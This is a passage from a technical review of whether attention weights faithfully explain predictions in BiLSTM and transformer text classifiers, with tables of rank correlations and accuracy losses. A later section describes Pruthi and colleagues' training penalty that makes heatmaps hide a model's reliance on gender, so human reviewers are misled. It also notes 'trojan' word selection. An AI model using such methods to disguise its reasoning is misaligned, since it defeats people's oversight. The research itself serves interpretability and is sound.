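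Tutek and Šnajder identify a related problem. Nothing in the classification objective encourages a BiLSTM to keep information about each word at that word's position, so the attention weight on a hidden state may reveal little about the word at that position. Among other fixes, they attach the original embedding to each hidden state, penalize hidden states that are far from it, and train the encoder to predict masked words as a second task. They report that such changes make attention more credible as a faithful explanation.

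Such remedies produce a different model, so they can't justify trusting an ordinary model's heatmap. They can also remove the encoder's accuracy advantage. On SST and IMDb, the diversity model is about as accurate as the word-by-word network, so someone who wants a readable heatmap on those datasets might as well leave the encoder out. But on Amazon, Diabetes and Tweets, the diversity model is five to seven points more accurate.

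## Comparing attention with other measures of word importance

In their other test, Jain and Wallace left the attention weights unchanged and compared them with two simpler measures of word importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the prediction, measured as a TVD, when we delete a word and rerun the model. Gradient importance is how fast the prediction changes, in either direction, as the input for a word gets slightly stronger or weaker. They held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients because they wanted to know how much each word matters given the attention shown in a heatmap.

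Both measures have a clear meaning because each describes how the output responds to a change in the input. If attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction, they should rank the words in a similar order to these measures, and Kendall's tau shows how closely the rankings agree. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as ground truth, and they conceded that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

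### Agreement by dataset

The table gives the mean tau between attention and each measure, with the negative class before the slash and the positive class after it. It lists the datasets in order of the gap between learned and equal weights, smallest first. The word-by-word encoder uses no context.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, word-by-word encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Texts with a significant gradient correlation, BiLSTM (%) |
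|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 93 / 81 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 31 / 48 |
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 59 / 58 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 100 / 99 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 100 / 100 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 100 / 100 |

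If there are no ties, two orderings with a tau of 0.4 agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. A tau of 0.08 means they agree on 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and a tau of 0.81 means they agree on about 90%.

A dataset's need for attention does not predict these values well. The two news datasets need attention about equally little, but with a BiLSTM, tau averages 0.39 on AG News and 0.11 on 20 Newsgroups. Using equal weights lowers F1 about 17 times as much on Diabetes as on AG News, yet tau is only 0.04 higher on Diabetes. The six averages loosely follow the order of need, but five lie between 0.37 and 0.43, so the ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths.

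It is unclear why tau is so low on 20 Newsgroups. The posts can't be the whole reason, because the word-by-word encoder reaches 0.65 on them. Similar hidden states could be a cause, since Mohankumar and colleagues measured a high conicity of 0.77 on this dataset, but they got the same value for the drug-reaction tweets, where Jain and Wallace found a tau of 0.45. The training set may also be too small. It has 1,426 posts, compared with 60,000 articles for AG News, and a BiLSTM trained on so few texts may end up with fairly arbitrary attention weights. Training one on 1,426 random AG News articles would test this guess.

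### What length does to tau

The share of texts with a significant correlation looks like a second measure of agreement, but it mostly reflects length, as Jain and Wallace point out. If two orderings of $T$ tokens are unrelated, tau has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2T+5)}{9T(T-1)}}$$

At the usual 5% level, tau must reach about 0.33 to be significant for a 19-token sentence, but only 0.03 for a 1,858-token discharge summary. Positive SST sentences and positive Diabetes cases have the same mean tau of 0.38, but the correlation is significant for 58% of the sentences and all of the summaries.

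In long texts, tau also depends very little on how the most important words are ranked. In a summary of 1,858 tokens, moving three decisive words from the top of the attention ranking to the bottom would lower tau by about 0.006. This may be why tau isn't higher for the positive Diabetes cases, which were the clearest example of a model that uses its attention weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few very reliable words improve agreement in these cases, but the mean tau is lower for them than for negative cases, with both gradients and leave-one-out.

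### Why the word-by-word encoder does better

Jain and Wallace blame the weak agreement on the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words. The algebra supports them, but it also shows that some agreement is automatic without a BiLSTM. With the word-by-word encoder, ignoring bias terms and a factor shared by all the words in a text, the gradient measure works out to

$$g_t = \alpha_t \, |s_t|$$

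This is the size of the word's contribution to the weighted sum. Deleting the word changes the sum by $\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}|z - s_t|$, the same amount as erasing its weight. Both measures contain the attention weight as a factor, so they would correlate with it even if training had put the weights on the wrong words. For example, if weights and evidence are unrelated and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal spread, tau between $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t|s_t|$ is 0.5. The values in the table are higher, at 0.65 to 0.81, but the shared factor makes them less impressive than they look.

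With a BiLSTM, word $t$ can affect the evidence at every position $u$, and the gradient adds up all these effects:

$$g_t = \left| \sum_{u=1}^{T} \alpha_u \frac{\partial s_u}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

Here $x_t$ is the strength of the input for word $t$. The weight at the word's own position is now only one of many in the sum. A word with almost no weight can still matter a great deal if a heavily weighted neighbor carries its information. The drop in tau is good evidence that this happens, which is a reason not to read the heatmap as a ranking of words by importance.

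Jain and Wallace considered whether noise from unimportant words could instead explain the weak correlations between attention and the other measures. They doubt it, because gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other much better than attention agrees with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, and noise should have lowered that agreement too. This argument is weaker than it seems, because their gradient measure roughly estimates the effect of removing a word, so it should match leave-one-out even on words that hardly matter. They also point out that attention over the word-by-word encoder agrees much better with leave-one-out, but part of that agreement is automatic.

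### Five newer methods

Gradients and leave-one-out are both crude measures. Neely and colleagues repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods, which divide the credit for a prediction among the words. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the text. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a blank input and traces the difference back to the words. The other two, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. Both approximate SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

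The researchers tested the BiLSTM classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two single-text and three two-text datasets. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model and explained each copy's predictions on 500 test texts. DistilBERT has several attention layers, so they combined the weights across layers using attention rollout. The table gives mean tau for some of the pairs.

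| Pair | BiLSTM: SST / IMDb / SNLI | DistilBERT: SST / IMDb / SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.13 / 0.14 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.05 / 0.18 / 0.16 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 / 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 / 0.73 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.14 / 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.11 / 0.09 |

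With a BiLSTM on single texts, the newer methods agree fairly well with one another but poorly with attention. On DistilBERT, almost no two measures agree, not even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity. The exceptions are methods that share an implementation, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which have a tau of 0.50 on SST.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. If the established methods don't agree with each other, none of them can serve as the standard. They also show that similar explanations can have unrelated rankings. For one SST sentence, nearly every method highlights the word "technically", but the average tau is 0.01. They doubt that every prediction has one ideal ranking of words for all methods to find. When two words together create a contradiction, for instance, it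 is unclear which should rank higher.

The first argument is convincing for DistilBERT and for two-text tasks, but much less so for the setting that Jain and Wallace criticized. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and Integrated Gradients relies entirely on its gradients, yet the tau between them is 0.50 on SST and 0.65 on IMDb. Attention is the outlier on these datasets. Differences in sign could explain some of the gap. All five methods give signed scores, so if a ranking keeps the signs, a word that is strong evidence against the predicted label comes last, even though attention may put it first. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by taking absolute values, and their tau on SST was 0.38 to 0.40. Attention weights are also the same whichever class we want to explain. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) argues more broadly that existing attribution methods for transformer classifiers often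 pick up signals irrelevant to the class in question.

If a method disagrees with the others, that might itself be a reason to distrust it. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of 20 random tokens with random labels, then compared attribution methods, though not attention. Because there was nothing to learn, the methods should have favored no position, but plain gradients strongly favored the start of the text in some models. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose position preferences differed most from those of the other methods was also the most biased. This is partly to be expected, since if most methods are close to unbiased, the one that differs most from them will also be far from unbiased.

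As an alternative to agreement, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods, asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, and running other diagnostic tests. Asking people about their intuition measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### The exact relation in a small transformer

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives formulas for a classifier with one transformer-style attention layer. Such a layer computes each attention score by comparing a query vector $q$ with a key vector for the word, and then averages a third set of vectors, the values $v_t$. A final linear layer $W_\ell$ turns the average into the output $z$, so a word's evidence is $s_t = W_\ell v_t$. With a single set of attention weights, the gradient with respect to the word's embedding $e_t$ is

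$$\nabla_{e_t} z = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - z}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce the values and keys, and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and it is the same for every word. The second is the effect of changing its attention score. Since $\alpha_t$ multiplies both, the size of the gradient tends to follow the attention weight, which explains some of the correlation that people observe.

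LIME replaces each deleted word with a placeholder. For long texts without repeated words, its score for a word is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\right)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and evidence that the placeholder would have in the same position. So LIME reports roughly how much more the word contributes than a blank would. If the word and the placeholder both carry no evidence, the score is close to zero however large the attention weight is. The formula also matched LIME's actual output well on a 99-token review with repeated words.

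The paper concludes that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention. In this model, at least, the attention weight is a correct part of what the other methods measure, but it omits the strength and direction of the evidence. In the paper's example review, attention ranks "popular" first, while the other methods rank "questionable" above it.

The formulas don't cover deeper networks. As a check, the paper compares LIME with first-layer attention in a six-layer IMDb classifier. For one negative review, the correlation is −0.42, and it rises to 0.67 when LIME's scores are replaced by their absolute values. This result fits the theory but comes from only one review.

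Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, using a language model with half a billion parameters. They averaged the attention that each word receives over all positions and all 336 sets of weights, and compared the result with the size of the gradients. Over 85 documents, the mean Spearman correlation, another rank correlation, was 0.53. It rose to 0.64 when they multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it scales.

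These correlations are much higher than the results for BiLSTMs, partly because Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau. For normally distributed scores, 0.53 corresponds to a tau of about 0.37, which is what Jain and Wallace found on IMDb. The higher figure corresponds to about 0.45, and the improvement again comes from adding information that the weights leave out. Both quantities also ignore sign and concern all of the model's next-word predictions, so the result is little evidence of which words support a particular label.

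### Why attribution methods disagree

In a linear model, all five of the newer methods would give essentially the same scores if they used the same blank input, because each word has a fixed effect regardless of the other words. High agreement may therefore mean only that a model treats words as nearly independent. That would explain why the methods agree for a BiLSTM on sentiment but agree much less on SNLI, where the label depends on how the words of two sentences relate.

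Once words interact, the methods measure different things. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing word and which blank input serves as the reference. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue instead that a trained model can have only one ranking of words by importance for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. This seems too strong, because two methods can disagree while each correctly measures something different about the same model, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed or when it is made slightly stronger.

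Different studies can find very different levels of agreement between the same two methods. Jukić and colleagues used the same BiLSTM design and explanation library as Neely and colleagues. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they found a tau of 0.35 on SST and 0.28 on IMDb, while Neely and colleagues had found 0.87 and 0.73. The two groups used different word embeddings, and other details of the setup may have differed too. Whatever the cause, a single figure for the agreement between two methods is not very reliable.

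Jukić and colleagues also object to tau itself. In their toy example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", two methods both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the six other words in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, although the explanations are practically the same. They prefer Pearson's correlation because it uses the scores themselves, and here it is 0.99. But one word determines nearly all of that value, so Pearson's correlation would hide real disagreement about the rest. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation in the other study and found similarly weak agreement.

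Agreement between attribution methods improves more when the model itself is changed. When Jukić and colleagues trained the BiLSTM to keep each hidden state close to its word's embedding, the average tau between attribution methods rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.60 on IMDb. For DistilBERT on SST, it rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Tutek and Šnajder designed this kind of training for attention, so mixing information from different words in the encoder seems to be a problem for other explanations too.

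Agreement also varies with the kind of text, though the evidence conflicts. Jukić and colleagues found the least agreement on texts that the model learned easily. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five methods, including one that multiplies attention by gradients. They measured how far the methods' lists of the 20 most important words overlapped, and found more agreement where their transformer was confident and the disease category was specific.

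The two studies also differ in their models and tasks, but their different measures of agreement could be enough to explain the conflict. An easy text may have a few obvious words that every method finds and many others that each method ranks differently. The methods' top 20 words would overlap well, but their rankings of all the words would correlate weakly. Computing both measures on the same texts would show whether easy predictions are harder to explain.

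## Tasks with two texts

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers that take one text, and Vashishth and colleagues think this is why attention seemed to explain predictions so poorly. They argue that attention is only a gate when there is one text, but that its weights do explain predictions when the answer depends on a second text, as when a model labels one sentence as contradicting another or answers a question about a passage. They make the same claim for translation, where the weights also depend on the words the model has already produced. If so, both sides of the 2019 dispute could be right, with Jain and Wallace correct about sentiment and topic classification and the researchers who found sensible patterns in translation heatmaps correct about translation.

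### Is attention over one text only a gate?

The argument starts from the general form of a gated layer:

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $f$ transforms the input, $g$ computes a score for each part of it, and $\odot$ multiplies the results element by element. Vashishth and colleagues let $f$ leave the hidden states as they are, use the attention score as $g$, and replace the logistic function $\sigma$ with a softmax. The output for token $t$ is then

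$$\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\left(c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)\right)$$

and adding these up over the tokens gives the usual weighted sum $h_\alpha$. With two texts, the score has an extra term:

$$e_t = c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

The vector $q$ is the last hidden state of the second text. Vashishth and colleagues say that attention does not reduce to a gate here, because the score of each token in the first text also depends on the second text.

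But in any single prediction, $q$ is fixed, so $W_2 q$ is a constant vector that plays the same role as $b$ in the one-text formula, and the layer is again a gate. The same first text can get different weights when it is paired with a different second text, but an explanation concerns one pair at a time. A gate can also depend on a second vector. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) gives the equations for an LSTM, whose gates depend on both the current word and the network's previous output.

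A weight that acts as a gate can still explain a prediction. Some classifiers first select a few words and then predict from those words alone, so each word's gate is either fully open or fully closed. Jain and Wallace, despite their doubts about ordinary attention, say that the selected words in such a model are responsible for its output by construction. Bastings and Filippova agree that these models can guarantee faithful explanations, but warn that they may be open to "trojans", where the choice of words itself encodes information about the label. Ordinary attention doesn't isolate words in this way, because its weights are rarely zero and hidden states mix information from different words. Both problems remain when there is a second text.

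### The losses from equal weights

Experiments provide better evidence for the claim. Vashishth and colleagues repeated their tests with equal and shuffled attention weights on two-text tasks and on English-German translation, using recurrent encoders. MultiNLI is an inference dataset like SNLI but with more varied sources. The translation datasets are Multi30k, which contains image descriptions, and News Commentary, which contains news text. Scores are BLEU for translation and percent accuracy for the other tasks.

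| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal in training and use | Equal in use only | Shuffled in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
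| Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (BLEU) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

In the same paper, training with equal attention weights never lowered a single-text model's score by more than one point, but it cut scores on two-text tasks by about half on average. Shuffling the weights also changed the predicted probabilities far more than it did on single texts, especially where one token held most of the weight.

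### What reaches the classifier

Much of this contrast comes from the design of the two-text model. It encodes each text separately, computes attention weights over the tokens of the first text, and passes only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states to the classifier. The second text enters through $q$, which is used only in the attention scores. With equal weights, the classifier's input is the plain average of the first text's hidden states, whatever the second text contains. The equal-we<br>ights experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict the relation between two sentences from only one of them.

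On SNLI, a model with equal attention weights scores 33.9%. This is about chance for three classes and slightly below the 34.3% it would get by always choosing the most common label, by Jain and Wallace's count of the test set. A premise such as "A man sleeps" can come with a hypothesis that it entails, contradicts or leaves open, so the premise alone is hardly any guide to the label.

Vashishth and colleagues also tested a second model, adapted from Rocktäschel and colleagues, in which the encoder of the second text starts from the final state of the first text's encoder. With learned weights, it beats the basic model on SNLI by 2.4 points. With equal weights, both models score 33.9% on SNLI and are within a point of each other on the other five two-text datasets, as we should expect if neither has access to the second text. Random weights, which also contain no information about the second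 text, lower the basic model's SNLI score by 41.6 points, almost the same drop as with equal weights.

On the question-answering tasks, equal weights seem to give the model access to the passage but not the question. The paper describes attention over the question instead, which would give the model the question but not the passage, but the scores don't fit that description. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained other models on data after making either the questions or the passages uninformative.

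| Dataset | Only the question informative | Only the passage informative | Equal weights, Vashishth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 18 | 53 | 51.7 |
| bAbI, two facts | 17 | 86 | 48.4 |
| bAbI, three facts | 22 | 60 | 44.4 |
| CNN | 25.6 | 38.3 | 32.6 |

The equal-weights scores on bAbI are far too high for a model that sees only the question. On CNN, the score is barely above the 30.5% that *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) reports for always picking the most frequent name in the article. On the longer bAbI stories, the equal-weights model scores lower than passage-only models, which suggests that averaging also loses some information from the passage. But this comparison is rough because Kaushik and Lipton used a different kind of network.

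### The same dataset with a different classifier

Neely and colleagues also trained a BiLSTM on SNLI, but they gave its classifier both texts. Their model computes attention over each text separately, without a query. It then joins the two weighted sums, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, and predicts the label from the result. With equal weights, each sum becomes an average that loses detail about its text, but the classifier still receives information from both texts.

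The next table compares the SNLI results. The model of Rocktäschel and colleagues comes from the original 2015 paper and is compared with a network that has no attention.

| Model | What the classifier receives | Learned attention | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishth and colleagues, basic model | Weighted sum of the premise | 75.7 | 33.9 | 41.8 |
| Rocktäschel and colleagues | Weighted sum of the premise, last state of the hypothesis | 82.3 | 80.9 | 1.4 |
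| Neely and colleagues | Weighted sums of both texts, their difference and product | 80.7 | 80.4 | 0.3 |

Neely and colleagues' gap of 0.3 points is within the spread between their training runs. On Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, accuracy is 82.9% with equal weights and 83.0% with learned ones. On MultiNLI it is 65.9% and 66.7%, a difference that could be real but is tiny beside the 26.6 points in the earlier table. Their SNLI model without learned attention even does 4.7 points better than Vashishth and colleagues' basic model with it. (DistilBERT, in the same paper, does lose about ten points on SNLI.)

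The two designs differ in more than one way. Neely and colleagues also dropped the query, so by Vashishth and colleagues' definition their model has two gates and no real attention. Under the gating argument, it is unsurprising that these gates hardly matter. The best available answer to this objection is the original model of Rocktäschel and colleagues, which has a query and also passes the hypothesis to the classifier. Attention raises its score by 1.4 points, or by 0.9 compared with a larger network without attention. In a more elaborate version, which computes new weights for every word of the hypothesis, the gain is 2.6 points. These results come from single training runs, and removing attention is not the same as making it uniform, because the network without attention carries the premise forward in the LSTM's memory, but all of the gains are far below 42 points.

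Vashishth and colleagues evidently left out the link from the hypothesis to the classifier when they adapted this model, since a model with the link would not fall to chance accuracy. The link also means that the model does not have to rely on the attention output alone, which is why Rocktäschel and colleagues warned readers to be careful with their heatmaps. Removing the link makes attention indispensable by design, so we learn little about the task from the model's need for attention.

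Learned attention on SNLI can add 42 points, about one point, or nothing measurable, depending on how else the model can use the second text to predict the answer. Whether attention is needed therefore depends on both the dataset and the architecture. In Vashishth and colleagues' results, the contrast between single-text and two-text tasks sets the performance lost by averaging a text against the performance lost by removing one.

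A cleaner experiment would add $q$ to the classifier's input and train again with equal weights. The loss on SNLI would probably almost disappear. On CNN it might stay large, because the unweighted mean of some 760 hidden states would have to preserve information about every name in the article, about 26 different names on average. The Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues, one of the first attention models for CNN, already passes the question to the classifier.

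Later discussions have mostly accepted the contrast without questioning it. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) repeats that single-text weights work like gates and that two-text weights were essential to explaining the model's reasoning. Bastings and Filippova cite the paper that drew the contrast when they ask whether researchers had analyzed the right task. Neely and colleagues write that their small gaps fit that paper's argument, although the two papers' results on SNLI differ by more than 40 points. Neither Bastings and Filippova nor Neely and colleagues discuss what the classifier receives.

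### What the weights have to convey

Even where the design forces a model to use its attention, the weights may not explain much. For example, the premise "A man sleeps" entails the hypothesis "A man rests" and contradicts the hypothesis "A man runs". A person explaining either label would point to "sleeps". But in Vashishth and colleagues' basic model, the premise has the same hidden states in both cases. If the attention weights were also the same, with 0.8 on "sleeps" both times, the classifier would receive identical input and give both pairs the same label.

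To classify both pairs correctly, the model must weight the premise differently for the two hypotheses. For example, training could make the state at "sleeps" evidence for entailment and the state at "man" evidence for contradiction, with the attention layer giving most weight to whichever state leads to the right label. The heatmap for the second pair would then highlight "man", which has nothing to do with why the sentences conflict. The model compares the sentences when it computes the attention scores, and the weights pass the result to the classifier. This resembles the trojan problem in models that select words. Trained SNLI models may do this more subtly, but they have to encode the label in the weights somehow.

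Attention is easier to use as an explanation in question answering. If a story says that Mary went to the kitchen and the question is where Mary is, a weight on "kitchen" selects the answer, and the classifier only has to output it. The weight can then work as a pointer, which is how people usually read heatmaps. It is reasonable to expect attention to explain predictions better on bAbI than on SNLI, even though both tasks involve two texts.

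Comparisons with other measures of importance give no evidence that attention generally explains predictions better on two-text tasks than on single texts. With a BiLSTM, Jain and Wallace found a mean Kendall's tau between attention and gradients of 0.20 on CNN, 0.17 to 0.30 on the bAbI tasks, and 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI. On single texts, nearly all of their averages were between 0.35 and 0.47. Results were similar for leave-one-out importance, with 0.16 on CNN, 0.11 to 0.31 on bAbI, and about 0.44 on SNLI.

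Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights in two-text tasks correlate with importance, but they used a different test, Serrano and Smith's, which compares erasing the highest-weighted item with erasing a random one. The difference in effect was small for single texts and substantial for two-text tasks and translation. This is good evidence that the highest-weighted item matters in these models, but weaker evidence about the ranking of the remaining words. We should also expect large effects in a model whose second text affects the output only through the weights.

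### Translation

The case that attention is needed is stronger in translation. The decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, keeps its own state, which records the words it has already written. With equal weights, it still has information from both texts, but it gets the same average of the source sentence at every step, when it needs a different part of the sentence for each new word. On Multi30k, a model trained with equal weights still reaches 20.9 BLEU, two thirds of the normal score, while a model trained with learned weights and then switched to equal ones reaches only 1.9.

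Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found a smaller but clear loss on the same dataset, averaged over five runs. They also asked whether needed weights have to sit on the words that people would expect. During training, they added a penalty for attention to a chosen set of tokens:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

The vector $m$ is 1 for the penalized tokens and 0 for the others, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total weight on the penalized tokens. In translation, these were the source words that an alignment program had matched to the word being written. The experiments also included toy tasks such as reversing a sequence, where the correct source token is known exactly.

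| Attention | Reversal: accuracy (%) | Reversal: weight on the correct token (%) | Multi30k: BLEU | Multi30k: weight on aligned words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100.0 | 94.1 | 24.4 | 20.6 |
| Equal | 88.1 | 4.7 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| None | 84.1 | 0 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Penalized, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 7.0 |
| Penalized, $\lambda = 1$ | 99.8 | 0.01 | 20.6 | 1.1 |

With the strong penalty, the model reverses sequences almost perfectly while giving practically no weight to the correct tokens. In translation, the mild penalty lowers BLEU by only 0.7, though it reduces the weight on aligned words almost to what they would get under equal weights. On both tasks, the model still does better with either penalty than with equal weights. So attention can be needed for good performance even when the heatmap highlights the wrong words.

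Part of the explanation is that the recurrent encoder copies information to neighboring positions. Some of the penalized models attended one or two positions away from the correct token. Others put all their weight on the first hidden state, much like a network without attention, yet performed better than one. Pruthi and colleagues found a few models that still beat the network without attention after they switched the attention off, and suggest that attention can help during training even if the finished model doesn't use it. If so, a performance gap between models trained with and without learned attention does not always prove that the finished model uses its attention weights.

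The first row of the table, however, favors attention. Without a penalty, the model put 94% of its weight on the correct token in reversal, and 94% and 99% in two other toy tasks. The results with the penalty show that nothing in the task guarantees that attention will fall on the right tokens, but they don't show that ordinary weights are usually misleading. The evidence from real translation is less favorable. Bastings and Filippova cite Ding and colleagues, who found that saliency methods, which measure how much each input word affects the output, aligned words better than attention did.

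### Asking people about the weights

Vashishth and colleagues had annotators judge whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant on bAbI as well as IMDb, again using 100 original and 100 shuffled heatmaps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 on IMDb and 0.82 on bAbI. The table gives the percentage of texts in each category.

| Top three words and prediction | IMDb, original | IMDb, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
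|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, prediction right | 79.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 9.5 |
| Relevant, prediction wrong | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Not relevant, prediction right | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Not relevant, prediction wrong | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

Annotators found the original weights plausible on both datasets and accepted nearly all of them on bAbI. When the weights were shuffled, they judged the highest-weighted words irrelevant in 88% of the IMDb texts and 78% of the bAbI texts. On those texts, the model was still right 85% of the time for IMDb but only 19% of the time for bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights reflect the model's reasoning on bAbI but not on IMDb.

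The result shows that the bAbI model's predictions depend on its attention weights far more than the IMDb model's do. Redundant text and the design of the network are enough to explain this difference, without supposing that one set of weights is faithful and the other is not. A review usually contains several words that reveal the verdict, while a bAbI story may mention the answer only once, among many irrelevant movements and objects. Shuffling the weights is therefore much more likely to lose the answer in the story, with or without a query. The bAbI model's classifier can also take account of the question only through these weights.

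One of their IMDb examples is a review that calls a film great and then says it is too bad that it isn't available on home video. The highest weights fall on "great", "too" and "bad", which they take as a sign of gating because the words suggest opposite sentiments. But if the model counted all three words, a faithful account of its prediction would have to include all three. The heatmap doesn't show whether each word pushed the prediction toward positive or negative, and adding a second text wouldn't show that either.

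The annotators' answers also measure only plausibility. The experiment would need another group of heatmaps that look sensible but misrepresent the model, to test whether people can tell them from accurate ones.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a test of this kind, though on a single-text task. They trained BiLSTM classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender helped to predict the label. Three graduate students looked at 50 heatmaps from each model. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention, and none from the model trained with the penalty on words that reveal gender, although that model relied on gender too. They rated the ordinary heatmaps 3.00 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the penalized model's heatmaps 2.67.

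## Removing learned attention from transformers

The recurrent classifiers in these experiments apply a single attention layer after an encoder has processed the whole text. A transformer such as BERT has no recurrent encoder, and self-attention is the only step in each of its layers that moves information between tokens. Making the attention weights equal therefore removes much of the model's ability to use context, as well as its ability to select words.

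### What equal weights remove

Each self-attention layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from the current state of every token. Token $t$ then receives a weighted sum of all the values:

$$a_t = \sum_{u=1}^{T} A_{tu} v_u, \qquad A_{tu} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_u / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The layer adds the result to the token's own state, and a small network then processes each token separately. A BiLSTM classifier has one set of $T$ attention weights per text, but a transformer has a separate set for each token, which makes a $T \times T$ matrix. Each layer has several heads, and each head produces its own matrix. The standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 179-token review produces 144 matrices with 4.6 million attention weights in total.

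With equal attention weights, every token in a layer receives the same vector from attention. This matters for sentences such as "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good", which contain the same words. A BiLSTM produces a different state at "good" when "not" comes before it, even if the attention weights are equal. In a transformer with equal weights, "good" receives a summary of the whole sentence but nothing specific from the word before it. The transformer gets word order only from the position information in the input.

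### Equal weights in DistilBERT

Neely and colleagues ran this test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with three training runs per dataset. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. It counts the training texts before they removed the longest ones.

| Dataset | Training texts | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 17,212 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 1.1 | 10% |
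| SST-2 | 8,544 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 1.9 | 12% |
| Quora | 323,426 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 5.6 | 50% |
| SNLI | 550,152 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 10.1 | 78% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 77.9 | 59.9 | 18.0 | 81% |

SST-2 is the two-class version of SST, and MNLI is another name for MultiNLI. Results vary by at most half a point between runs, so even the losses on the two sentiment datasets are probably real. The same researchers' BiLSTM lost less than one point on each of the five datasets.

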